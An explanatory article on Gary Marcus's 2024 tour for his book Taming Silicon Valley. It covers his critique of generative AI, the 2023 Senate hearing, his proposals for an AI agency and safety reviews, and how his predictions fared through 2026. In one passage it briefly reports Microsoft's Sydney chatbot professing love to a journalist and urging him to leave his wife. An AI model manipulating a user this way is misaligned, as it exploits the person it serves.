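# Gary Marcus's 2024 book tour for Taming Silicon Valley

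## What was the tour, and why did Marcus write the book?

From 16 September to 19 November 2024, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave talks and interviews and appeared on podcasts to promote *Taming Silicon Valley*, his short book about artificial intelligence (AI), which MIT Press published on 17 September. He argued that the AI then on sale was unreliable and oversold, that the companies behind it had gained too much influence over policymakers, and that citizens would have to demand binding rules themselves. The tour stopped in San Francisco, Stanford, New York and Seattle, with many more stops online. California's governor vetoed a closely watched AI safety bill two weeks into the tour, and Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November, before the last five stops.

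### From children's verbs to chatbots

Marcus came to AI through psychology. He is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, and he wrote his doctoral thesis with the psychologist Steven Pinker on a puzzle in how children learn English. A child who hears "went" every day will still sometimes say "goed". Adults don't say "goed", so the child must be adding the regular "-ed" ending where it doesn't belong. The puzzle was whether this takes a mental rule or whether association alone could produce it. The question mattered to computer science because association is roughly what a neural network does. A neural network is a program that adjusts a very large number of numerical connections until its outputs fit the examples its builders supply. Marcus told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that the thesis was also about how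 such networks learn and why people learn differently. He said he had been thinking for 30 years about when machines can generalise and when they can't.

Marcus wrote about his doubts in *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001, and again in 2019 in *Rebooting AI*, written with Ernest Davis. But he has also worked in the industry, founding two AI companies, Robust.AI and Geometric Intelligence, and selling the latter to Uber in 2016. He recounts in *Taming Silicon Valley* that he learned to code at eight, and that at fifteen he wrote a Latin-to-English translator on a Commodore 64, which got him into college two years early.

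The book and the talks rely on a few terms. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code using patterns learned from large collections of data. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict likely text. Because likely text is not always true, an LLM sometimes presents a falsehood as fact, which people in the field call a hallucination. In the Hendrix interview, Marcus gives the example of a chatbot stating that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across the full range of intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Marcus rejects the scaling hypothesis, the view that more data, more computing power and bigger models are enough to reach AGI.

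### Tay, Sydney and the Senate

For most of his career, Marcus wrote about the science rather than the politics. He says that until early 2023 he thought companies like Microsoft and Google were handling AI sensibly, and he mainly cites the history of two Microsoft chatbots as evidence of what changed.

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016. Users baited it, and in less than a day it was repeating Nazi slogans. Microsoft switched it off (within 12 hours, Marcus told Hendrix), and the company's president, Brad Smith, later wrote a book about responsible technology. In the same period, Google kept its chatbot LaMDA in-house for years because it considered LaMDA too unreliable to release.

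In late November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months 100 million people had used it. In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot, Sydney, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, told the *New York Times* writer Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw Sydney as it had withdrawn Tay. Instead, the company made minor changes and kept Sydney running, and a few weeks later it laid off a team of responsible-AI researchers. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Marcus thinks the two episodes show how Microsoft changed after it saw how much money chatbots might bring in.

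Two chatbots are a small sample, and the cases differ somewhat. Tay failed because users set out to corrupt it, while Sydney made its declarations in a conversation with one journalist, so a company might reasonably scrap one product and repair the other. The layoffs, Nadella's remark, and the later news that Microsoft had received warnings about this kind of behaviour before Roose's article are stronger evidence for Marcus's reading. Hendrix also raised the companies' likely reply, that they go to Capitol Hill, fund work against disinformation and support some legislation. Marcus answered that money explained half of their conduct, and the other half was that "they have no idea what to do about it." He compared them to factories that once dumped chemicals in the water and left society to clean up, a comparison he was still using in November.

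His second disappointment was with Congress. On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023). The three witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Marcus (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Marcus had already backed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced models. The industry's position was milder. According to Fortune (2023), Altman and other executives said they welcomed some oversight but warned against heavy-handed rules, and Montgomery asked for "precision regulation". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, called the hearing "a critical first step towards understanding what Congress should do."

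Marcus told the senators that irresponsible companies, wide deployment, weak regulation and unreliable technology had combined into a "perfect storm". To show how easy disinformation had become to produce, he had a friend ask ChatGPT for a story about space aliens who conspire with Congress to keep humanity on one planet. The story took a few minutes and included invented FBI officials and made-up quotations from Elon Musk.

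Marcus left the hearing elated. In June, in *Two Models of AI Oversight*, Marcus (2023) called it "in many ways, the highlight of my career" and praised the senators for their humility about having acted too slowly on social media. By the time he finished the book, the elation had gone, and he wrote that Congress had "not risen to the occasion". In Marketplace's *It's not too late to change the future of AI* (2024), he concluded that the task falls to the public, because the companies won't regulate themselves and the government can't be relied on while the companies hold so much power over it.

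### The book

Marcus previewed the book at Columbia Business School under a different subtitle, *How to Protect Our Jobs, Safety, and Society in the Age of AI*. The published subtitle, *How We Can Ensure That AI Works for Us*, places more responsibility on readers. In the introduction, Marcus argues that generative AI is deeply flawed, that the companies' conduct does not match their talk of responsibility, that they and much of the press exaggerate what the technology can do, and that power is collecting in the hands of a few unelected executives.

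Part I is a "reality check" on generative AI and its dangers. Part II covers money and rhetoric, and how, in Marcus's view, big technology companies have misled the public and the government. Part III covers policy, mainly for the United States, and ends with Marcus's argument that trustworthy AI may need an entirely different technical approach. An epilogue explains how readers can help. Accounts differ on how many policies Part III contains. The promotional description that several hosts reused refers to eight suggestions, the introduction refers to "eleven demands", and Marcus told Hendrix that he had come up with "11 or something like that".

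### The stops

The publicity began the day before publication with Politico's *Breaking the Silicon Valley hype machine* (2024), an 18-minute podcast with Steven Overly. On publication day, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran an interview with Marcus, Skeptic released *Taming Silicon Valley*, an episode of Michael Shermer's podcast, and *Fortune* published an excerpt from the book titled *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024).

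He then went to California. A regional events calendar lists the Commonwealth Club's *Taming Big Tech and AI* (2024), a conversation in San Francisco with Rachael Myrow of the public broadcaster KQED, on Monday 23 September, though the event's video page is undated. Seats cost $30, or $10 online, and students got in free. The next morning he was at Stanford with the computer scientist Peter Norvig for Stanford HAI's *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). A week later he spoke online for the Cambridge Forum with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, in GBH Forum Network's *AI: Servant or Master* (2024). Norvig and Russell wrote the textbook from which a large share of the world's AI students learn the subject, but they were not necessarily his opponents. Stanford billed Norvig as moderator and promised that he and Marcus would explain why current AI is "both morally and technically inadequate".

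Marcus also gave interviews, mostly on podcasts, around the time of these events. Daniel Barcay interviewed him for the Center for Humane Technology's *We Have to Get It Right* (2024). The Center later posted a correction because Marcus had put the reliability of GPS at 98%, while the federal standard is 95%. Cindi Howson of the software company ThoughtSpot interviewed him for 45 minutes in *Can We Tame AI Before It's Too Late?* (2024). Two other interviews are undated. One is a podcast with Andrew Keen on Keen On America, and the other is The Deep View's *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future*, a written interview with video. That interview probably dates from the second half of September, since its writer calls o1 OpenAI's newest model and says the company is still in talks over a funding round.

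On 29 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. Marketplace noted that Musk had supported the bill, while many of his competitors in AI had opposed it. The veto was well timed for Marcus, who was touring the country arguing that technology companies had captured policymakers, though eight of the fifteen dated items below had already appeared.

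The tour has a gap of almost six weeks after 2 October, which includes the election. The New York Public Library had planned *Gary Marcus with Julia Angwin* (2024), a conversation with the investigative journalist who founded Proof News, for 18 September but moved it to 12 November, a week after the vote. Marcus appeared on Marketplace the next day, and then on Jeff Wilser's podcast AI-Curious in *AI's Leading Critic* (2024). He finished in Seattle, first with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang in Town Hall Seattle's *Gary F. Marcus with Ted Chiang* (2024), and the next day at Seattle University with Onur Bakiner, who directs its Technology Ethics Initiative.

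Marcus became more pessimistic about his proposals after the election. He told Marketplace that hopes of regulating AI in the United States had "probably just diminished greatly". In Seattle, GeekWire reported, he thought it unlikely that any of his proposals would pass in the near term, "given the change in regime". But he had already doubted in the Hendrix interview, recorded before publication, that Congress would create the AI agency he wanted any time soon.

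| Date (2024) | Host, and who spoke with Marcus | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Politico, Steven Overly | Podcast | Audio |
| 17 September | Skeptic, Michael Shermer | Podcast | Audio, list of topics |
| 17 September | *IEEE Spectrum* | Press interview | Text |
| 17 September | *Fortune* | Book excerpt by Marcus | Text |
| 22 September | Tech Policy Press, Hendrix | Podcast | Audio, full transcript |
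| 23 September | Commonwealth Club, Rachael Myrow | Public conversation, also online | Video |
| 24 September | Stanford HAI, Peter Norvig | Seminar, also online | Recording |
| 26 September | Center for Humane Technology, Daniel Barcay | Podcast | Audio |
| 1 October | Cambridge Forum through GBH Forum Network, Stuart Russell | Online lecture | Announcement |
| 2 October | ThoughtSpot, Howson | Podcast | Audio, a few quotations |
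| 12 November | NYPL, Julia Angwin | Public conversation, with livestream | Announcement |
| 13 November | Marketplace, Meghan McCarty Carino | Radio interview and podcast | Audio, edited transcript |
| 14 November | AI-Curious, Jeff Wilser | Podcast | Audio, timestamps |
| 18 November | Town Hall Seattle, Ted Chiang | Public conversation | Audio, press report |
| 19 November | Seattle University, Onur Bakiner | Public conversation | Students' summary |

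Nobody listed in the table ran a company that builds large language models. Marcus seems to have regretted this, since the AI-Curious episode has a segment on his hopes for a proper debate with the industry's leading figures.

The Hendrix transcript is the best evidence of what Marcus said, followed closely by the edited Marketplace transcript. GeekWire reported on the Chiang conversation, and Town Hall Seattle (2024) released a recording of it as a podcast two days after the event. The evidence for the Seattle University talk is much weaker. Thirteen students in Bakiner's comparative politics class wrote the summary, *Gary Marcus on Taming Silicon Valley* (Crary, Deleon Guerrero and colleagues), and at least one detail looks garbled. They describe Marcus and a friend in Germany asking "Oculus, an AI image generator" for an Italian plumber and getting Nintendo's Mario, but Oculus is a brand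 of virtual-reality headset. Marcus had told Hendrix about the same result in September, as part of a study he and a co-author had published in *IEEE Spectrum*, so the students probably described the result correctly but misnamed the generator.

Attendance is unknown. The hosts' event pages list prices, rooms and starting times but no attendance or viewing figures. The New York Public Library said that it generally overbooks these evenings to ensure a full house, but that does not show how many people came on 12 November.

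## Was Marcus right that generative AI was oversold?

The abstract for Marcus's Stanford seminar describes AI as "wildly oversold". He bases this on a technical argument he first made in 1998, that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples but break down on others. If he is right, bigger networks will solve more of the familiar problems but still won't reason reliably about unfamiliar ones, and companies that expect to reach AGI by building bigger networks are promising something they can't deliver.

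### Copying numbers

In 1998 Marcus gave small neural networks the very easy task of copying a number, which meant learning the identity function, f(x) = x. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. The networks then copied some even numbers they had not seen in training. But he told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*, that on odd numbers "they would systematically fail".

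The reason is the last binary digit, which is 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one. With four digits, 6 is 0110, 12 is 1100 and 7 is 0111. Suppose the network has one input and one output for each digit. During training the correct last output is always 0, so the network can get that digit right by producing 0 whatever the input. It also can't learn what a 1 in the last place means, because training changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, and the last input is always 0 and so sends no signal. Given 7, such a network will tend to produce 0110, which is 6.

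The rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, and put 0 there" fit the training examples equally well. Most people would guess the first, but the network learns the second. Marcus describes this as the difference between interpolation (filling gaps between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). In the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a 2026 conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, he compared the training examples to a cloud of points. He said networks generalise reasonably well inside the cloud and start to break down outside it.

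The result is sound, but it depends on the design of the network. Each digit had its own connections, so nothing the network learned about the other digits could help with the last one. A network that used the same connections for every digit would have copied odd numbers too. Modern language models reuse their connections across a text and train on vastly more varied material. The 1998 experiment therefore can't settle what they can do, and Marcus needed evidence from chatbots.

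### Boats, chickens and kiwis

His favourite example on the tour was a river-crossing puzzle. In the familiar version, a traveller has to ferry a goat, a cabbage and other passengers across a river without leaving the goat alone with the cabbage. Chatbots solved it, and Marcus pointed out that the internet is full of solutions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent him a changed version in which a man and a woman want to cross and have a boat. Marcus's ten-year-old daughter said they should both get in the boat. Marcus told Hendrix that a chatbot instead had the man row over, leave the boat, swim back, somehow recover the boat and then fetch the woman.

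ChatGPT failed in a different way when it invented a pet chicken named Henrietta for Marcus. According to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings*, Tim Spalding had asked it for a biography of Marcus that mentioned his pet. Marcus guesses that the model mixed his Wikipedia page with data about *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, a children's book illustrated by Gary Oswalt. Nobody can confirm this, and Spalding's request assumed that Marcus had a pet. Marcus had a better example in Galactica, a Meta chatbot that wrote that Elon Musk had died in a car crash in March 2018. Musk has been in the news almost every day since, so a system able to weigh evidence would have rejected the claim.

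Anecdotes like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often. *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), the paper by six Apple researchers that Marcus cited to Hoffmann, was more systematic. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from a standard set of school mathematics questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed.

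The researchers also added irrelevant details to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, since size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and gave 185. These details cut accuracy by up to 65%, though by only about 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The paper is good evidence that the models of 2024 relied heavily on familiar patterns, but the much smaller drop for o1-preview suggested that the weakness might not be permanent.

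### Stupid and dangerous

Marcus calls AI both incompetent and a threat. Some of his critics see a contradiction in this, but he doesn't, because most of the harms he described don't require intelligence. In the book, he writes of "bafflingly stupid errors" in systems that almost every large company was trying to use. An employer who screens applicants with a chatbot may reject a ballet dancer for a programming job because few dancers in the training data were programmers. Fraudsters and propagandists don't mind that a machine produces falsehoods, and may prefer it.

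Marcus argues that instructions don't reliably help, because a system that only approximates how people use words has no firm grasp of "don't lie" or "don't discriminate". He also thinks people trust fluent text too readily, a tendency he calls the "gullibility gap". Freethink recounts that the technology site CNET published AI-written articles in 2023 that its editors were supposed to check, and readers found "very dumb errors" in them. Marcus's proposed remedies included testing systems before release and building a different kind of AI.

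He explains this second remedy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. LLMs, he says, resemble System 1. Classical or "symbolic" AI, which uses explicit facts, rules and logic much like an ordinary computer program, is closer to System 2. Neural networks learn well from large amounts of data but reason poorly, and symbolic systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two. Marcus's example of success is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system for predicting protein structures, whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in October 2024. He admitted to Hoffmann that the combination would not be enough by itself, saying it "might get us part of the way there".

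Marcus complained that nobody would pay to find out whether alternatives to scaling would work. He told Hendrix that, by his estimate, about $50 billion had gone into scaling over two years, and he called the result an intellectual monoculture. He compared it to biology in the 1920s, when, he said, researchers wrongly assumed that genes were made of protein rather than DNA and spent heavily on finding out which protein. He wanted the government to fund the alternatives.

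### What he predicted

Marcus made four claims in 2024 that later events could test. He said that scaling had reached diminishing returns, and told Freethink that "nothing is really much better than GPT-4". He also said AGI was not near, and offered Musk a $1 million bet against Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2025. A friend raised the stake to $10 million, but Musk answered neither offer. Marcus thought the business was a bubble. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) says that generative AI "will soon flame out". *Gary Marcus' keynote at AGI-24*, Chartable's summary of his talk to AGI researchers that summer, mentions a possible "AI winter". He told Hendrix that within five years people would look back on the bet on scaling and say, "What were they thinking?"

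### Did progress slow?

"Diminishing returns" can refer to a model's prediction error or to its useful abilities. Researchers usually describe the benefit of scale with a power law, in which the avoidable part of the prediction error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is computing power and b is a small positive number. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power multiplies that error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase removes only about 11% of what is left. Returns diminish by definition under this law, and supporters of scaling knew it. The dispute was over whether useful abilities would stall.

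Deep learning didn't hit a wall. The journalist Garrison Lovely counts at least three occasions when writers declared in headlines that AI had hit one, starting with an essay by Marcus in March 2022. *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026), written in late 2025, compares progress to a relay race. Each technique improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and by then researchers have moved on to another. The "wall" of late 2024 appeared at about the same time as o1 and the other reasoning models, which developers trained by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

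Lovely's account also supports part of Marcus's case. If progress depended on new ways of training models, then making them larger was not enough by itself. That narrower claim has held up better than his claim that the whole approach was nearing its limits.

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the main events of 2026: in May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, in September OpenAI proved the Navier-Stokes problem, and in October OpenAI produced hundreds more results. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote about the announcement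 that day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away.

An open conjecture has no solution in the training data to imitate. These proofs are therefore very hard to reconcile with Marcus's 2024 claim to Hendrix that such systems fail when they "really need to reason". He could still say that the proofs are close enough to known mathematics to lie inside the cloud of points. But he has never said how to measure that distance, and without a measure nobody can show that a given success counts as extrapolation.

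### Marcus's reply

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, conceded that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", but said it could also be a clever use of Lean with no value outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the procedure nor the failure rate. That is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about general intelligence, though it doesn't affect the proofs.

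Marcus called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing". But in his second reply, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argued that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also had Lean, which Marcus calls symbolic AI, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that many people had spent years writing for Lean. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, and a computer can't check a diagnosis the way it checks a proof. Marcus compared the achievement to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

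Marcus's point about checking is strong, and he says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. The chess comparison is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, while companies sell Claude models for all kinds of office work. Marcus also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give people insight and these don't. Their objection concerns the proofs' value to mathematicians much more than whether the machines can reason.

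### Is AGI near?

Marcus would have won his bet with Musk. At the end of 2025 no system matched people across the full range of intellectual work, and none does now. Marcus cites the Riemann proof, arguing that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the work. But a model that can do so much of that work gives some reason to doubt that AGI is distant, unless its skill stays confined to mathematics. Marcus gave no date of his own for AGI, so his claim that it was "not near" can't be judged right or wrong.

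The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. Norvig, who shared the stage with Marcus at Stanford, was later the guest on *AGI Is Here*, an Info-Tech Research Group podcast episode whose full title includes the claim that it "doesn't matter anymore". The Stanford announcement mentions no disagreement between the two men, but people can agree that today's systems are unreliable and still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

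Marcus's argument that generative AI is unreliable has probably held up better than the rest of his case. Freethink cited estimates from 2024 that chatbots hallucinated between 3% and 27% of the time. The range is wide partly because the rate depends on the questions, so a single figure for all of AI would mean little. Marcus told Hendrix in 2024 that chatbots generally needed "a human in the loop", and in November 2026 he still thought AI too untrustworthy for many uses. Even the Riemann proof relies on Lean's check of every step rather than on trust in the model.

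### The bubble

Marcus's forecast that generative AI would soon flame out did not come true. More than two years later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) conceded that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". But he also wrote that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, apart from a single quarter in which, he says, Anthropic received heavy subsidies from Musk.

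In the same essay, published on 13 November 2026, he argued that the end might finally be near. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares in the computing company CoreWeave had fallen 54%. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, and he thought it would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. According to Mowshowitz, the market dropped so far later that month that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

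A full collapse could still come, and it would be a bad one if, as Marcus says, trillions of dollars are being invested. But Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and investors who sold then would have missed three years of growth. Because his warning has no date, it can't be proved wrong and isn't much use for deciding when to sell. The earlier and more specific part of his forecast has held up better. He said in 2023 that companies using similar methods and data would fight price wars and struggle to make profits, and profits are still scarce.

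### Who gets credit for the tools?

By 2026 Marcus was claiming the industry's progress as support for neurosymbolic AI. Developers surround their language models with a "harness" of ordinary software, such as loops, conditions and Python interpreters. "That harness is really symbolic AI," he told Greene, and he says most recent progress has come from such additions. He also counts the proof assistant Lean as symbolic AI.

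Anonymous readers had already argued about this in an online discussion of his essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*. One thought the essay's whole point was that the industry's leaders had long dismissed the need for symbols. Another objected that if giving a language model Python is a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

Both readers have a reasonable argument, because "neurosymbolic AI" can mean two different proposals. If it means that language models work better when conventional software calculates and checks for them, Marcus was right, but few engineers would now disagree. On the tour he also seemed to want systems that hold explicit knowledge of the world and reason from it. In the Riemann project, a language model produced the proof with Alpöge's guidance and Lean checked it, so the hard part of the reasoning did not come from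 the symbolic software.

Marcus is just as loose about what would prove him wrong, which he says is a pure LLM that never hallucinates and always reasons reliably. No person could meet that standard. And since the leading companies now give their models tools, he can credit any success to the tools and blame any error on the LLM. He set a deadline of September 2029 for his prediction about regret but didn't specify whose regret would count. The "comprehension challenge" he proposed in 2014 is a fairer test. A system watches a film that is not in its training data, then explains why the characters act as they do and why a line is funny. It has to do this as well as the average viewer, and Marcus told Hoffmann he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that could.

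## What rules did Marcus ask for, and would they work?

The main proposal in *Taming Silicon Valley* is a new federal agency for AI. Marcus calls it "the single best thing that Congress could do", and he wants it to be permanent, powerful and quick enough to keep up with the technology. Several of his other proposals, such as safety reviews and audits, would need such an agency to run them.

### The case for an agency

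Marcus's argument begins with how fast AI changes. He told Hendrix that the AI of 2024 was clearly different from that of 2020, and that the AI of 2026 would probably be different again. Congress can't pass a new law every time a new model behaves differently from the last one, as GPT-6 might from GPT-5.

Marcus cited an exchange with Senator Dick Durbin at the 2023 hearing. According to Marcus, Durbin said the Senate was too slow to make policy about individual technologies and that this wasn't its job, though Marcus admitted to "putting words in his mouth". The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record shows that Marcus had the gist but overstated it. Durbin said of Congress and rapid innovation that "we're not designed for that", and doubted that Congress could respond quickly or expertly enough. He didn't say the job belonged to someone else, but he asked which existing agency could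 do it. Marcus answered that several could do parts of it but that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation. Durbin hoped Congress would create one, but pointed out that it would have no power over AI from abroad.

Marcus also argues that existing law has gaps, for example in defamation. One chatbot accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. Defamation law usually depends on intent, Marcus says, and a machine has none. He praised Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, for using her existing powers well, but he called the overall arrangement "muddling through". IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed at the hearing, where she wanted existing regulators to oversee AI. She noted that companies are already responsible for discrimination in hiring or lending, whether or not they used AI.

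The gaps in existing law are real, but they alone don't justify the agency Marcus wants. If defamation law doesn't fit chatbots, Congress can amend it. An agency becomes necessary only if new gaps appear faster than legislators can close them, so Marcus's argument about gaps depends on his argument about speed.

Marcus's model for an AI regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA employs people who understand medicine, consults outsiders and decides drug by drug, so senators don't have to study the trial data for the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers after the hearing, Marcus (2023) suggested starting from the FDA's organisation chart, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or risks.

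Congress already delegates technical decisions to the FDA, but that doesn't mean a new agency would make them well. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" any regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley thought agencies usually end up serving the industries they oversee (regulatory capture), and he proposed letting injured people sue instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more, but he wanted to keep them as an option.

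Marcus doubted that Congress would act soon, partly because of bureaucratic politics. He told Hendrix that a new agency would intrude on the jurisdiction of many existing ones, and recalled how hard it had been to set up the Department of Homeland Security. In IVN's *Gary Marcus on AI Regulation*, he said the American political system "wasn't set up to push through things effectively".

### Review and licensing

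Marcus and Sam Altman both talked about licences at the hearing, but they meant different things, and Marcus used the word in two senses.

Marcus most consistently asked for a review before release. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Marcus began with a safety review like the FDA's for anything that would reach about 100 million people. The company would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside scientists would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Second, he wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Small research releases would need only "simple registration", Marcus wrote. He told the senators that a company could release a system to a million or ten million people and find the problems while they were still small.

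It is less clear what Marcus meant by a licence. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that a company should have to make its safety case "in order to get that license", which makes the licence the approval at the end of the review. Four weeks later, in his written answers, he asked for all deployed generative AI to be licensed and watermarked so that investigators could trace any harm to its source. That kind of licence would serve more to identify a system than to approve it. By the time of the tour he was emphasising review. He told Hendrix that companies should test risks and benefits before a wide release, and licences appear in none of the book's eleven policy headings.

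Altman wanted an agency to license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licence if the developer broke safety standards. His scheme covered development as well as release. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how to set the threshold, Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. He told Hirono that the licences were for future systems approaching AGI, not for what models could do in 2023.

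| Proposal | Which systems | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's review | Those released to about 100 million people | Make a safety case to outside experts |
| Marcus's tracing licence | All deployed generative AI | Get a licence and watermark the output |
| Altman's licence | Models above a threshold of capability or computing power | Pass safety tests and independent audits |

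ChatGPT already had 100 million users, so Marcus's review would have applied to a product like it, while Altman's licence would mostly have applied to products OpenAI had not yet built.

A regulator could use both the user threshold and the capability threshold, because each leaves out some harmful systems. Marcus told Hirono he was frightened by Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and source code. Outsiders had built it within weeks of an OpenAI release, and it could have done serious damage long before it had 100 million users. A capability threshold might cover a tool like that but not a mediocre chatbot that gives millions of people bad medical advice.

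### Training data and copyright

Marcus wants developers to disclose what they train their models on. He told the senators that a test score means little if the testers don't know whether the answers were in the training data. Disclosure would also help researchers look for political bias, since a model trained mainly on the *Wall Street Journal* will answer differently from one trained on Reddit.

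Under the proposal, for example, writers and artists could check a list of the works in a training set to see whether a company had used theirs, and ask for payment. Marcus wanted companies to train on copyrighted work only if the copyright holders had opted in. "If you train on it, you buy a license to it," he said. Government inspectors could ask whether a particular picture was in the data, and the company would pay for the audits.

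But a list can't show which works contributed to a particular answer. Marcus told Hendrix that generative AI breaks its sources into small pieces and reassembles them in statistically probable ways, without keeping track of where the pieces came from. He therefore proposed a deadline, perhaps three years away, after which any system that couldn't identify and pay its sources would lose legal access to copyrighted work.

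Buying a licence before training is practical, and Marcus acknowledged that companies had started to do a little of it. The deadline is much harsher, because it would have cut off the industry's main technology from copyrighted material unless researchers solved a problem that nobody knew how to solve. OpenAI told Britain's House of Lords that it couldn't train leading models without copyrighted works. Marcus answers in the book that OpenAI could pay for them, which is fair, but the richest developers can pay most easily. Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, objects that Marcus is asking the public, much of which is used to piracy, to side with billionaires who have spent decades accumulating intellectual property.

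American courts have not adopted Marcus's rule. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that in June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use, which needs no permission, though one said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

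### Eight proposals or eleven?

A review by DataEthics.eu, *Gary Marcus’ New Book “Taming Silicon Valley”* (2024), lists the headings of Part III as data rights, privacy, transparency, liability, AI literacy, independent oversight, layered oversight, incentives for good AI, an AI agency, international governance, and research into trustworthy AI. These are the eleven demands in the book's introduction. The publisher's description mentions only eight suggestions, "from data rights to layered AI oversight to meaningful tax reform". The first eight headings cover that range and end with incentives, so my guess is that the publisher may have counted only those, perhaps from an earlier draft. If so, the publisher left out the AI agency.

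Data rights would give people some say over the information that companies collect about them. Marcus worries that employers will record workers' keystrokes and use them to train the AI that replaces those workers. He also wants companies to be liable for harm they cause indirectly, such as when propagandists use their tools to mass-produce falsehoods. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects social media platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Marcus told the senators that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it, and that difference is a good reason not to extend the same protection to chatbots.

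Layered oversight means that officials and independent scientists check AI systems before and after release. The tax proposal would reward companies for building "pro-social" AI, but someone would have to define "pro-social", and companies would have a strong incentive to make their existing products fit the definition. Marcus also wants more publicly funded research, particularly on AI that can reason about human values. He points out that the US government has long funded research in medicine and aeronautics.

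The book also calls for a binding international treaty. Marcus had already proposed an international AI agency in *The Economist*, and he told Durbin that companies would benefit too, because training a separate model for each of 190 countries would be expensive. He admitted the diplomacy was "over my pay grade". DataEthics.eu notes that the Council of Europe opened an AI convention for signature in 2024 and that the European Union and the United States signed it, but it would cover private companies only if governments chose to apply it to them.

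### How much is a chatbot like a drug?

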